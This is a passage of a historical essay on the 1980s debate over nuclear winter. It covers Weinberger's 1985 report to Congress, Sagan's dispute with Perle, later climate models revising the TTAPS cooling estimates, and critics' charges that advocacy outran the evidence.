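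Congress required Weinberger's report in Section 1107 of the Defense Department's authorisation act for 1985. The law gave him until 1 March 1985 to send the armed services committees of both houses a report the public could read. He had to review the research on how nuclear war would affect the climate and living things, and evaluate what it meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence. He also had to explain how the government would use the results in its policies, and analyse what the Soviet Union was doing with the same research.

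### What Weinberger conceded

Weinberger accepted that nuclear winter was physically possible. He described how winds would spread smoke from fires and the ground beneath would cool, and wrote that there was "fairly general agreement" that a major nuclear attack could have these consequences. In his preface he said that the worst climatic effects in some analyses would probably surpass the better understood effects of nuclear war. He thought even the milder ones might threaten human survival on a scale similar to the war's other horrors.

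Weinberger said that some cooling might occur, at least over the northern mid-latitudes, but that the department could not predict its size, duration or geographical pattern "even in gross terms". Sagan said nearly the opposite, that scientists could get the climate effects "to the first order rather well". They differed partly because they were answering different questions. Weinberger included the uncertainty about what a particular attack would burn, while Sagan's phrase best fits the climate's response once the amount of smoke is known.

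Weinberger also quoted a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the department. It had concluded that existing knowledge could not rule out either months below freezing or a war without long-term climatic effects. One of these outcomes could still be far more likely than the other. Weinberger gave no probability for either, and he did not repeat Wagner's expectation that most scenarios would produce a nuclear winter.

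He wrote that his view was consistent with that of the National Academy of Sciences panel, which had reported in December 1984. The panel had emphasized the danger more than he did. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless some of the uncertain quantities were near the mild end of their ranges or scientists had overlooked something that would reduce the harm.

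### Where the uncertainty lay

Weinberger considered the amount of smoke probably the most uncertain quantity in the TTAPS calculation. The same warhead could start very different fires depending on the target, the weather, the season and the time of day. An analyst would need to know the fuel at each target, the smoke it would give off, the heat needed to ignite it, and whether hills or haze would block the fireball's heat.

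He wrote that the TTAPS study had not taken these factors into account. This was too strong, since TTAPS had used average values for fuel and smoke, as he acknowledged in his next paragraph. He called using averages "not unreasonable" for a study at that level of detail, but objected more convincingly that the averages could be badly wrong.

His best evidence came from R. D. Small and B. W. Bush, two researchers the department had funded. They examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. For each one they estimated the monthly weather, the area that would ignite, the available fuel, the spread of the fire and the smoke. Their smoke total was more than 30 times smaller than the comparable TTAPS figure for July and nearly 300 times smaller for January.

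The difference applies only to fires in forests and other wild land. TTAPS estimated that cities and suburbs alone would produce about 137 Tg of smoke in the baseline war, which is more than the 100 Tg at which Sagan expected severe effects to begin. Small and Bush's work was good evidence that one TTAPS estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, but it did not show that the estimate for cities was also wrong. Weinberger presented it only to illustrate how large the uncertainties were.

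Dust was also hard to estimate. The amount of fine dust, which matters most to the climate, was uncertain by about a factor of ten because most open-air nuclear tests before 1963 had not measured it or had taken place over the wrong kind of ground. This uncertainty affected the TTAPS scenario of an attack on missile silos, in which dust caused all the cooling.

Weinberger then explained the limits of a one-dimensional model. Because TTAPS spread the smoke over the whole hemisphere at the start, temperatures in the model fell much faster than they would in reality. The study also assumed that the air would clean itself at the normal rate, although heavy smoke might slow or speed up the process. He said he did not mean this as a criticism, since simple models give useful first insights.

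The first results from three-dimensional models, which he described as very preliminary, also suggested both weaker and stronger effects. Rain might remove much of the smoke in the lower atmosphere as it spread, but sunlight might lift the remaining smoke and keep it aloft for longer. Very large amounts of smoke would be more likely to spread and cool the whole globe in summer.

The Defense Department spent little to resolve these questions. Its budget for the research was $400,000 in fiscal year 1983, $1.1 million in 1984 and $1.5 million in 1985, with $2.5 million planned for 1986. The Department of Energy spent roughly another $2 million a year. Weinberger supported a programme to coordinate several agencies' work, but he did not expect reliable results soon.

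In Section 1107, Congress had also asked about the consequences for living things. Weinberger said only that a severe change in climate could severely harm the survivors and the biosphere. He thought nobody could draw competent conclusions while the climate predictions were so uncertain. But biologists don't need to know which prediction is right to estimate what would happen to a wheat harvest if the summer were 5 degrees colder, or 15. Congress could have used such estimates to judge whether a mild outcome would be tolerable.

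### Why the weapons policy stayed the same

Weinberger concluded that the possibility of climatic effects "only strengthen[s]" the case for preventing nuclear war. For him, this meant keeping a strong deterrent, a force that can answer any attack and so discourages an enemy from starting one. He noted that the government had assessed other global effects of nuclear war before. Each time, it had concluded that its basic policy would be sound even if the effect proved widespread and severe. He reached the same conclusion about climatic effects.

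Weinberger argued that existing policy was reducing the danger to the climate. Over about 20 years the United States had cut its number of nuclear weapons by some 30% and their total yield by nearly a factor of four. More accurate missiles could destroy a target with a smaller warhead. He therefore opposed a freeze, which would stop the United States from replacing old weapons with more accurate ones. At the Senate forum in 1983, Velikhov and Kapitsa had supported a freeze while discussing nuclear winter.

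Smaller warheads do not necessarily produce proportionately less smoke, as the TTAPS case of an attack on 100 cities had shown. Weinberger objected to analyses that assumed attacks on cities. He wrote that American strategy did not target population, and that threatening civilians was neither prudent nor moral. But a fire produces the same smoke whether the attacker meant to kill civilians or to destroy a factory. He also wrote that deterrence required the United States to threaten the military, political and economic assets that Soviet leaders valued most, and many of those are in or near cities. American policy also could not determine where Soviet warheads would land.

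Weinberger rejected the argument that the United States could relax its efforts at deterrence because fear of a nuclear winter would restrain the Soviet Union. The scientific uncertainty supported him on this point, because an effect that American scientists could not predict with confidence was a poor substitute for a force that Soviet leaders knew existed. Those leaders might not believe the predictions, or might plan an attack that they thought was too small to change the climate.

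Weinberger and Sagan agreed more about arms control than their conclusions suggest. The United States had proposed cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000. That would have left 10,000 between them, not counting weapons carried by bombers, which was more than three times the upper end of the range Sagan gave in July 1984. Weinberger conceded that the cuts achievable in the near term would probably do little to reduce the consequences of a war in which both sides used most of their weapons, and Sagan's answer to that problem was much deeper cuts.

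Weinberger's answer was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme for shooting down missiles in flight, which critics called "Star Wars". He wrote that even a single layer of defences might protect the atmosphere more than any arms reductions the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

Whether missile defence would prevent a nuclear winter depends on how many warheads get through. In a critique of missile defence that the Federation of American Scientists published in 1984, a group of Soviet scientists considered three layers that each stopped 90% of the warheads reaching them. Out of 10,000 warheads, ten would get through. A single such layer would let through 1,000, which is within Sagan's range for causing a nuclear winter. The defence would also not reduce the smoke from American warheads exploding in the Soviet Union.

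Weinberger was willing to consider further measures when the science improved. Warheads that penetrate the ground before exploding might start fewer fires, and so might explosions closer to the surface, though these could produce more fallout. The agency responsible for civil defence thought changes were impractical until researchers knew more. The report therefore met the legal requirement to discuss policy but proposed no immediate change in response to the climate findings.

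### Sagan against Perle

The two House subcommittees took up the report on 14 March 1985. Sagan testified, and Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense for international security policy, defended the department's position. One concern at the hearing was that the department had accepted the idea of nuclear winter only several decades into the nuclear age, which suggested that it might be missing other effects too. Another was that it had requested only $2.5 million for the research, about one dollar in every 16,000 of a budget of nearly $40 billion. That budget appears to be the one for research and development, since the department's total budget was several times greater.

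According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan complained that the Defense Department had used its study to justify existing policies instead of reappraising them. He said he would give the study a D as a graduate paper, or perhaps a C minus if he was in a good mood. Perle replied that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan, only a "shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement", and that he would not even give it an F.

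Sagan's most specific criticism was that the study had "grave omissions". It did not examine what a nuclear winter would do to food production, plants, animals and society. Congress had asked for the biological consequences in Section 1107, so Sagan was asking the department to do what the law required. Perle's complaint about policy was weaker, because the same law required the department to discuss policy as well as science, and nearly half of Weinberger's report discussed policy.

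The newspaper's summary made the department's concession sound more definite than it was. It reported that the Pentagon agreed with Sagan that smoke and dust "might" bring temperatures worldwide below freezing. Weinberger had accepted this as a possibility, but he had also written that the department did not know whether months of freezing or a much milder disturbance would follow, and the article did not mention the milder outcome.

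Perle argued that an effective deterrent was the best assurance against a nuclear winter, and defended the plan to continue research on missile defence. Sagan dismissed missile defence as a "Maginot Line in the sky", after the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. He said one would have to be "loony-tunes" to bet the human race on it. Perle accused the scientists of political naivety.

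Both men could start from the same climate finding because it could not settle their main disagreement. The expected harm from nuclear war depends on how likely a war is and how much damage it would do. If a policy halves the chance of war but leaves arsenals large enough to make a war three times as deadly, the expected number of deaths rises by half. Perle argued mostly that a strong deterrent would keep the chance of war low, while Sagan argued that much smaller arsenals would limit the damage without weakening deterrence too far. TTAPS had calculated how smoke would affect temperatures, but its model could not show how many warheads it takes to deter an attack.

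Weinberger and Sagan also drew opposite conclusions from the uncertainty. Weinberger took it as a reason to wait for better research before changing targets or weapons. Sagan had argued in Foreign Affairs that a prudent government should assume a low threshold for nuclear winter and cut its arsenal further. Neither said what result would make him abandon his policy.

Sagan and Perle also disagreed about how to improve the science. Sagan proposed that American and Soviet researchers assess the danger together. Perle refused, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. Weinberger's report had made the same charge in detail, accusing Soviet scientists of borrowing an obsolete American climate model, feeding it worst-case estimates from other people's work and then claiming to have confirmed those estimates independently. The report also said they had repeatedly ignored an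 American request for data from Soviet nuclear tests and large fires.

The charge that the work was not independent had some basis, since Alexandrov and Stenchikov had taken their estimates of lost sunlight from Crutzen and Birks. But it was a poor reason to reject a joint project, which could have made Soviet access to American computers and models conditional on sharing the missing data. The Federation of American Scientists thought that the leaders of the Soviet scientists' committee were serious about arms control and that it was wrong to dismiss the committee as mere propaganda. Weinberger wanted all the nuclear powers to share a common understanding of the climatic effects, but Perle turned down Sagan's suggestion for working towards one.

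## How later models reduced the cooling, 1984 to 1990

While Sagan and Perle argued about weapons in March 1985, climate scientists were replacing the single column of air in the TTAPS study with three-dimensional models. Land cooled much less in the new models. In the 1983 study's baseline war, land cooled by 38 °C, from its yearly average of 13 °C to about −25 °C. By 1990 the same five scientists expected a full-scale war in midsummer to cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by 10 to 20 °C on average. Better models account for most of the difference. The scientists also revised their smoke estimates, some up and some down, and overall they expected a darker sky than they had in 1983.

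### Ocean heat, season, patches and rain

In *Nuclear Winter*, the General Accounting Office (1986) reported to Congress that other scientists mainly criticised TTAPS for averaging over the globe, leaving out the seasons, and treating the Earth as either all land or all ocean.

In a three-dimensional model, wind carries some of the sea's heat inland. When a critic objected that TTAPS had left this out, Sagan replied in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* (1986) that TTAPS had stated in the original paper that the cooling would be roughly 30% smaller in continental interiors and 70% smaller along coastlines. Those corrections would reduce a 38 °C drop to about 27 °C inland and 11 °C on the coast. This was a fair answer to a scientist who had the paper, but not to someone who had only read about the cooling in Parade.

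The new models also showed how much the season matters. In the simulations that Turco and colleagues reviewed in 1990, smoke released in winter cooled the land by only several degrees, while smoke released in spring cooled it almost as much as in summer. A spring war was more likely than a summer one to bring frost, because the land would start out colder. TTAPS used yearly averages, so it had exaggerated the effect of a January war and did not account for the added risk of frost in April.

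Patchy smoke lets through more sunlight on average than the same amount of smoke spread evenly. An even layer with an optical depth of 2 lets through 14% of direct sunlight. If the same smoke covers only half the area, its depth there is 4, and the average over the whole area rises to 51%. The ground under the smoke would get less than 2%, so patchiness reduces the average cooling but increases it there.

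Scientists changed their minds about one correction, the amount of smoke that rain would remove. Some of the people the General Accounting Office consulted thought rain might remove so much smoke at the start that no lasting cloud would form. TTAPS had assumed that rain would immediately remove 25 to 50% of the smoke from urban fires. But *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), a review for the US Air Force, described five three-dimensional simulations of the cloud above a burning city. In most of them, rain removed less than 5% of the smoke.

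Fresh soot repels water, so few droplets form on it. A fire also fills the air with so many other particles that the water is spread among droplets too small to fall as rain. By 1990 the TTAPS group had lowered its estimate of the immediate loss of soot to between 10 and 25%. Weather fronts might wash out as much as another third in the first few days, but only if the particles attracted water well.

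### The first three-dimensional studies

Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published one of the first American three-dimensional studies of nuclear winter in 1984. Global models of the time divided the Earth's surface into boxes about the size of Colorado and averaged the weather within each one. The boxes were small enough to distinguish the middle of a continent from its coasts, but much too large to show rain over one burning city. Modellers were also only beginning to simulate the movement of smoke.

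The three modellers published a further analysis of such simulations in 1985. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, cited it among several studies that reinforced the cooling mechanism in the TTAPS paper. Turco was defending his own theory, but he was right about the mechanism. The new models differed from TTAPS on how cold the land would get, but they also predicted that thick smoke would cool it sharply.

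The National Research Council's panel, led by George Carrier of Harvard, announced its findings in December 1984. It had 18 members, and another 29 scientists contributed. The panel assumed a war of 6,500 megatons. According to Turco and colleagues, the panel and TTAPS both calculated that the smoke would have an average optical depth of about 1.4 over the Northern Hemisphere, counting only the light it absorbs. Both had assumed that a gram of smoke absorbs the light falling on 1.5 to 2 square metres, so this depth corresponds to about 180 to 240 Tg of smoke.

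The panel called severe effects a "clear possibility" and judged that the outcome was about as likely to be worse than its baseline as better. This makes the baseline a middle estimate but doesn't show how far off it might be. The panel would not endorse any particular number from its calculations and considered the results useful only for showing how serious the consequences might be. The effects could be several times larger if the attackers exploded more of their warheads at ground level, where they raise the most dust.

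Congress seems to have received a wrong figure for the panel's cooling. The General Accounting Office reported that summer land temperatures could drop by 50 to 77 °F (28 to 43 °C) for several weeks. Sagan gave the drop in most estimates as 10 to 25 °C, which is 18 to 45 °F. Someone had apparently converted the drop as if it were a thermometer reading, so 10 °C became 50 °F and 25 °C became 77 °F. This added 32 °F to both ends of the range and made a cautious panel look more alarming than TTAPS.

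### SCOPE and the harvest

The largest study of the period came from the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions. Hundreds of scientists from about 20 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked on it for three years and finished in September 1985. They tried to avoid both the mildest and the worst assumptions, according to SCOPE's *Executive Summary*. They examined a war of about 6,000 megatons and more than 12,000 warheads, though they thought the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres mattered more than the total.

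SCOPE estimated that 50 to 150 Tg of smoke would remain after the first day's rain, including about 30 Tg of elemental carbon, the black part that absorbs sunlight. For this estimate, it assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50% of the smoke, an assumption it called a major uncertainty in every assessment so far. If 30 Tg of carbon spread over the northern mid-latitudes, it would block at least 90% of the sunlight.

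SCOPE estimated that land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40 °C within a few days. As the smoke thinned and spread, average summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes could fall to those of autumn or early winter for weeks or more, with spells of midwinter cold in continental interiors. After a winter war, conditions in many areas might at first be no worse than a severe ordinary winter. SCOPE therefore gave both a very large cooling and a fairly moderate one for the same war, and a journalist could have quoted either accurately.

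SCOPE's second volume was about living things, the subject that Weinberger had declined to examine. Sagan reported that, according to both SCOPE and the Royal Society of Canada, Canadian wheat and barley would survive a cooling of 2 or 3 °C with little harm but fail completely if the growing season were one degree colder still. Reducing the forecast cooling from 25 to 12 °C therefore would not change the outcome for those crops.

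Crops also depend on trade. Countries far from the war import fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and seed, much of it from countries that would be targets. Japan imported more than half its food, so it could face mass starvation even if no warhead, fallout or cold weather reached it. SCOPE estimated that if every country had to live on local farming without these supplies, the Earth could feed only about a tenth of its population. If people had to live off wild plants and animals, it could feed only a tenth as many, about 50 million.

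These are estimates of how many people the planet could support under certain conditions. A war might not create those conditions, and SCOPE did not predict that it would. But the argument about lost trade does not depend on extreme cold, so it was less vulnerable than the TTAPS temperatures to later changes in the climate models. It also supported SCOPE's conclusion that the indirect effects of a large war could do more harm worldwide than the explosions.

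### Smoke that lifts itself

Robert Malone and four colleagues, including Brian Toon of TTAPS, built a model at Los Alamos National Laboratory, another US weapons laboratory. In the model, wind carried the smoke, rain removed it, and sunlight heated it. In summer, the heated smoke rose into the stratosphere. The warm smoke layer also suppressed the rising air below it that makes rain.

This correction made the predicted effects last longer. SCOPE estimated that smoke from a war fought between spring and early autumn could stay up for several months or more instead of days, and that some of it could remain for over a year and cool the whole globe by several degrees. But the Los Alamos model reached only 32 kilometres up and covered only the first 40 days, so it could show smoke escaping the rain but not how long that smoke would stay up.

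Sagan called the duration perhaps the greatest uncertainty left in the subject. He thought chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere might weaken the soot over time. Later laboratory work suggested that ozone, the most likely agent, would need at least a year or two to destroy the soot.

In his review of the work at Los Alamos and by two other groups, Turco reported that land could cool by up to 35 °C within a week in the summer half of the year. He wrote that the new temperatures were "very similar" to those of 1983 when one made "proper comparisons". Such a comparison could involve halving the cooling from one-dimensional models to allow for the oceans, as the 1990 TTAPS review did before setting it beside the three-dimensional results. That is a reasonable way to test whether the models agree about the physics, but the agreement comes after the largest correction, and most people who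 had heard about nuclear winter had heard the uncorrected number.

### What the auditors told Congress

The General Accounting Office sent its report to both houses on 27 March 1986. It had interviewed scientists and policy analysts inside and outside the government, and it found nuclear winter plausible but very uncertain. Some of the uncertainty would always remain because nobody could predict which targets an enemy would choose or what the weather would be. Laboratory fires and better models could reduce the rest, though several scientists expected this to take years.

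Its most useful finding for Congress was that most of the scientists it consulted, whether or not they favoured the theory, doubted Sagan's claim that a fixed number of warheads would set off a nuclear winter. They thought a small attack would cause one only if several conditions coincided, such as clear weather and targets full of fuel. They thought any threshold was more likely to be an amount of smoke, soot and dust. Sagan had also started from such an amount, so they were objecting to how he converted it into a number of warheads. His proposal for the arsenals rested on that conversion.

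The Defense Department had changed nothing. An official on the Joint Chiefs' staff said planners still considered only the immediate blast when assessing a nuclear weapon's effects. Congress, dissatisfied with Weinberger's report, had ordered another for March 1986. It had also urged the president to propose a joint study to the Soviet Union, the idea Perle had rejected.

The auditors presented arguments on several sides of the policy question and recommended more debate. The White House science office objected that even discussing policy gave the theory more validity than it deserved. The auditors rightly disagreed. Readers can consider what would follow if a claim were true without accepting it, as long as someone tells them how doubtful it is, and the auditors did so on nearly every page of the report.

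Federal spending on the research remained small, rising from about $3.5 million in fiscal year 1985 to $5.5 million in 1986. Sagan complained that the government had advertised $50 million over five years, but that only $500,000 of the first year's money was for the National Science Foundation and almost none was for biology. Officials wanted to be sure of the climate effects before they paid for work on crops, which Sagan called "a prescription for never studying the biological consequences at all".

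### From winter to autumn

In the summer of 1986, Foreign Affairs, which had carried Sagan's case for deep cuts, published the best-known revision, *Nuclear winter reappraised*, by Thompson and Schneider (1986), two of the modellers from Colorado. The paper recast nuclear winter as a nuclear autumn. The podcast Skeptoid describes it as perhaps the most cited and most critical paper on the TTAPS predictions, but adds that the two men did not dismiss the idea.

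The new name fitted the three-dimensional results quite closely, though "winter" could also be right for larger amounts of smoke. The 1990 TTAPS review took 25 °C as a normal land temperature in summer, 13 °C in spring and autumn, and 0 °C in winter. With an optical depth of 1, SCOPE's central case, the models cooled land between 30 and 70 degrees north by about 13 °C in July, which would leave it at 12 °C, an autumn temperature. With a depth of 3, land cooled by about 22 °C to 3 °C, which is close to winter.

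The word "autumn" can also mislead, because a real autumn comes after the harvest, whereas October temperatures in July could harm crops that are still growing. In the July simulations, rainfall over land in the same latitudes fell by about 75%, whether there was a little smoke or a lot. The summer monsoon failed over Asia in most of the models. Even the smallest amount of smoke cut sunlight by about 40%.

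People outside the field heard a simpler message. Within months a critic, Seitz (1986), told readers of The Wall Street Journal in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* that the theory was dead. Fellman later described it in The Scientist, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, as making a comeback in a version "far from being a Halloween horror story", though it had not gone away in the scientific literature.

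### The smoke estimate stays loose

Better climate models could not show how much smoke there would be. In *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, Penner (1986) reviewed the published estimates for each factor that determines the optical depth. The estimates varied so much that a modeller could predict either minor or massive effects on the climate, depending on which published values they chose.

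Estimates for fires outside cities changed quickly. SCOPE questioned some of the assumptions behind Small and Bush's low estimate, which Weinberger had cited, and raised the amount of fuel about tenfold. Turco pointed out that wildland smoke was secondary under either estimate.

He was more concerned about plastics, which earlier studies had largely ignored. He estimated that the industrial countries had about 400 Tg of plastics and synthetic fibres in use, and would have perhaps twice as much by the end of the century. Burning plastic gives off black, sooty smoke. He calculated that in a war in 2000, plastics alone could produce a global optical depth of 0.1 to 1.2, compared with about 0.5 from all the smoke in the TTAPS baseline. He concluded that they "would seem to guarantee" some effects like those of a nuclear winter. Even with the hedge, "guarantee" was much too strong, because his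 range spanned a factor of twelve and depended on forecasts of plastics production.

The Air Force reviewers began their review in 1984 by visiting four research centres, and concluded that the early researchers had behaved very responsibly, choosing middle values where they had to guess. Four years later, they found that newer studies predicted less surface cooling for the same amount of soot, but gave more confidence that a war would make life harder for survivors far from the fighting. They also warned that, with so much uncertainty, even scientists who try to be objective may believe what they want to.

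### What the TTAPS authors kept and gave up

In January 1990, Turco and his four colleagues published their own reappraisal in *Science*. They replaced the old smoke calculation with an inventory of what would burn.

| Fuel | Amount burned (Tg) | Share that becomes soot | Soot (Tg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and lumber | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Oil and oil products | 600 | 6% | 36 |
| Plastics | 200 | 8% | 16 |
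| Asphalt roofing | 125 | 10% | 12.5 |
| Vegetation | 150 | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| Total | 5,075 | about 2% | 105 |

Oil, plastics and asphalt make up less than a fifth of the fuel but produce about 60% of the soot. If rain removes 20% of all the soot, 84 Tg remain. Spread over the hemisphere, this soot would have an optical depth of 2.3 if each gram absorbs the light falling on 7 square metres, well above the 1983 value of 1.4.

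The authors had lowered their fuel estimates, and for some materials, such as construction lumber, the new inventories were only a third to a half of the earliest estimates. But they had raised the share of burning material they assumed became soot, from about 0.5% in 1983 to an average four times as high. The largest item in the table depends on the share they chose for wood. Small, well-ventilated wood fires in laboratories turned at most 0.4% of the fuel into soot, while fires of about 100 kilograms with a restricted air supply turned up to 3% into soot. The authors chose 1% because they expected burning buildings to be short of air. But a city fire is far larger than these test fires, and at the bottom of the authors' own range, 0.2%, the wood would yield 8 Tg of soot instead of 40.

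They allowed for such choices with an optical depth range of 0.24 to 10.4. Even the lowest value would cut sunlight over the hemisphere by about 35%, but the cooling would then be nearer 5 °C than 20 °C.

Large wildfires offered some evidence of how smoke affects temperatures at the ground. In 1982 smoke from Alberta lowered daytime temperatures in the north-central United States by 1.5 to 4 °C. In 1987 smoke from Chinese fires cooled Alaskan days by 2 to 6 °C. Later that year smoke lay over the Klamath River valley, near the Oregon-California border, for three weeks, and some daytime temperatures were 20 °C below normal. Night temperatures hardly changed, so the 24-hour average fell by much less. The fires provided measurements of cooling under smoke, which the theory had lacked in 1983, but the cooling lasted only days or weeks, and the smoke absorbed less light than soot from a burning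 city would.

The paper still held that about 100 megatons, in 100-kiloton warheads aimed at city centres, could produce an optical depth of about 1. It added that an attack on oil refineries could do the same with even less explosive power, because a few hundred refineries held most of the world's refining capacity. It still projected local cooling of up to 35 °C, and it reported a new danger, severe ozone loss in the Northern Hemisphere.

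By 1990 they no longer described nearly every inland region as frozen for months. They wrote instead of subfreezing summer temperatures "in some regions", and noted that the models differed considerably on how widespread the freezing would be and how long it would last. They called the changes since 1983 "relatively minor", because revisions in different directions had largely cancelled out. That is a fair description of their average cooling once one allows for the sea, but not of the difference between a continent at −25 °C and one at 12 °C with frosts inland.

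### Separating the models from the smoke

The table shows the smoke and the cooling in each study. The soot figures in the last three rows are based on the TTAPS group's 1990 assumption that each gram of soot absorbs the light falling on 7 square metres.

| Study | Smoke or soot aloft | Optical depth over the hemisphere | Cooling of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 baseline | just over 200 Tg of smoke | about 1.4 | 38 °C from the yearly average on an all-land planet; about 27 °C inland after the authors' allowance for the sea |
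| National Research Council panel | roughly 180–240 Tg of smoke | about 1.4 | probably 10–25 °C in summer |
| SCOPE | 50–150 Tg of smoke, with about 30 Tg of carbon | about 0.8 for the carbon | 20–40 °C under dense patches; average summer temperatures down to autumn or early winter levels |
| Los Alamos and two other groups, as summarised by Turco | various | various | up to 35 °C within a week in the summer half of the year |
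| July simulations reviewed by Turco and colleagues, little smoke | about 11 Tg of soot | 0.3 | 5 °C on average |
| The same, central case | about 36 Tg of soot | 1 | 13 °C on average; 30–35 °C or more on the coldest days inland |
| The same, heavy smoke | about 109 Tg of soot | 3 | 22 °C on average; 30–35 °C or more on the coldest days inland |

In the July simulations, each tripling of the optical depth adds roughly 8 or 9 °C to the average cooling. At the TTAPS depth of 1.4, that pattern gives about 16 °C of cooling, compared with 38 °C in the one-dimensional model. The change of model therefore reduced the cooling by about 22 °C at the same optical depth. Lowering the depth from 1.4 to SCOPE's central value of 1 reduces it by only another 3 °C. The comparison is rough because TTAPS used average sunlight for the year and the later models used July's, but the change of model clearly had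 the larger effect.

Most of the 22 °C comes from the warming influence of the sea. If half the land were inland and half coastal, the allowances in the original TTAPS paper would already have reduced 38 °C to about 19 °C. Predictions for the worst days in continental interiors hardly changed between 1983 and 1990, but the predicted average cooling fell because land near the sea stayed much warmer than it had in a model of a planet with no sea.

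The same pattern shows why the 1990 estimate did not fall further. At an optical depth of 2.3, the average cooling is about 20 °C, the top of the TTAPS range. The higher TTAPS soot estimate had restored about 4 °C of the cooling that the better models had removed. By then, the models' predictions for land differed by less than 50% after adjusting for differences in the smoke, while the highest optical depth in the TTAPS range was more than 40 times the lowest.

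## The charge that advocacy outran evidence, and the Kuwait fires of 1991

By 1990 better models had resolved much of the disagreement about how far a given amount of smoke would cool the land. But they could not resolve critics' complaint that Sagan and his colleagues had misled the public about how much they knew. Critics accused the group of advertising its results before other scientists could read them, drawing precise figures from a crude model, dwelling on the worst cases, tying the science to disarmament and treating anyone who objected as a political opponent. Some of these accusations hold up much better than others. In January 1991 Sagan made a forecast about smoke from oil wells in Kuwait that, unlike his forecast of nuclear winter, scientists could check within months.

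### A publicity firm and a closed review

The organisers of the 1983 Washington conference hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli, in April 1983, the same month that scientists met to examine the findings. Howard Maccabee, a physician with a doctorate in nuclear engineering and medical physics, reported this in Reason in 1985. Citing the firm's chairman, he put the cost of the campaign at $100,000. He thought paying for publicity before publishing a study was more like stock-market manipulation than honest research. Maccabee was also an advocate, having led a group of doctors who promoted civil defence, which Sagan considered largely hopeless.

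Russell Seitz was a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs when he declared the theory dead in a 1986 Wall Street Journal article. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (Seitz, 2016) reprints the article on his website. In the article, Seitz claimed that the firm received an $80,000 retainer before the April review began. He also claimed that the campaign spent more on video and advertising than on the science in the 1984 fiscal year, but he gave neither sum.

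Sagan answered that the group had delayed publication for peer review. He could point to the April meeting and to the paper's acceptance by Science before the Parade article. Seitz replied that the meeting was closed, which the organisers said was to avoid sensational coverage, and that Sagan refused to release the transcript. Seitz also said that most of the participants he interviewed did not describe a friendly reception, and that Sagan then sent the participants a questionnaire and picked out his two dozen favourite comments.

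Seitz was building a case against the group, so his account of the mood at the meeting may be slanted. But Sagan also had a stake in the dispute, and without a transcript nobody outside the meeting could tell which of them was right.

Even the paper left gaps when it appeared in December. Seitz complained that the authors had replaced 136 pages of supporting data with a reference marked "in preparation". Other scientists could still work through the main steps, and within a year the National Research Council's panel had done so and reached the same optical depth. The early publicity therefore did not stop scientists from checking the work, although the public heard the claims first.

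### A simple model and severe cases

John Maddox, the editor of Nature, wrote in 1984 that nuclear winter was not yet established. Maccabee quotes him as saying that talk of some consequences of nuclear war "had better be postponed until the underlying assumptions are better understood". In a January 1986 letter to Nature, Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT, called research on nuclear winter "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

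Turco and colleagues' paper contained caveats, including the words "necessarily imprecise" in the abstract and rough corrections for ocean heat, so Emanuel's charge fits some of the public statements better than the paper. When the academy panel reported in December 1984, for example, Sagan presented its findings as an endorsement. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel, objected in a letter to The New York Times that the panel had emphasised very large uncertainties and that the problem did not need "partisans claiming that it is settled".

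Seitz mocked the TTAPS model as a "featureless, bone-dry billiard ball". He also argued that it rested on a long series of conjectures, and compared the odds of all of them being right to those of tossing 40 heads in a row. Those odds are about one in a trillion, but the comparison is misleading because estimates, unlike coin tosses, don't have just two outcomes. An estimate of the fuel in a city can be 20% too high and still be useful, and errors can offset each other. By Seitz's reasoning, no model with 40 uncertain inputs would be useful, including the later models he cited against TTAPS.

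Seitz also wrote that the group had leaned towards the worst case for dozens of its numbers, and he quoted Michael McElroy of Harvard as saying, "They stacked the deck". The Air Force's reviewers disagreed because they found that the group had used mostly middle values.

The complaint is stronger against the biologists. According to Maccabee, they based their projections on a 10,000-megaton war, twice the size of the TTAPS baseline. They also assumed that firestorms would carry 30% of the soot into the stratosphere. At the Washington conference, Paul Ehrlich said that after a full-scale war "odds are you can kiss the Northern Hemisphere good-bye". He also said there was "simply no question" that a nuclear war of any size would have catastrophic long-term effects, so nobody needed to wait for more research.

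Urgency was a fair reason to speak early. If a war could start at any time, a warning delayed five years for better models might come too late. But urgency did not settle the scientific question. TTAPS had not shown that every nuclear war, however small, would be catastrophic, since even its smallest case put 1,000 warheads on city centres.

Critics overclaimed too. Maccabee thought the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia counted against TTAPS. It put about 200 million tons of particles into the stratosphere, close to the mass of smoke in the TTAPS baseline, and the Northern Hemisphere cooled by only 0.4 to 0.7 °C. But equal masses of volcanic particles and soot have very different effects, because volcanic particles are mostly transparent and scatter sunlight, much of it onwards to the ground, while soot absorbs it. Maccabee also wrote that a climatic catastrophe was "probably impossible"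 if attackers deliberately avoided cities, although he acknowledged that many military and industrial targets are in or near them.

Seitz's best evidence was the nuclear autumn paper by Thompson and Schneider. They had written that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis were now very improbable, but they still expected a cooling that could ruin harvests. Seitz went much further when he wrote that nuclear winter had "been laid to rest".

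### Disarmament and the critics' interests

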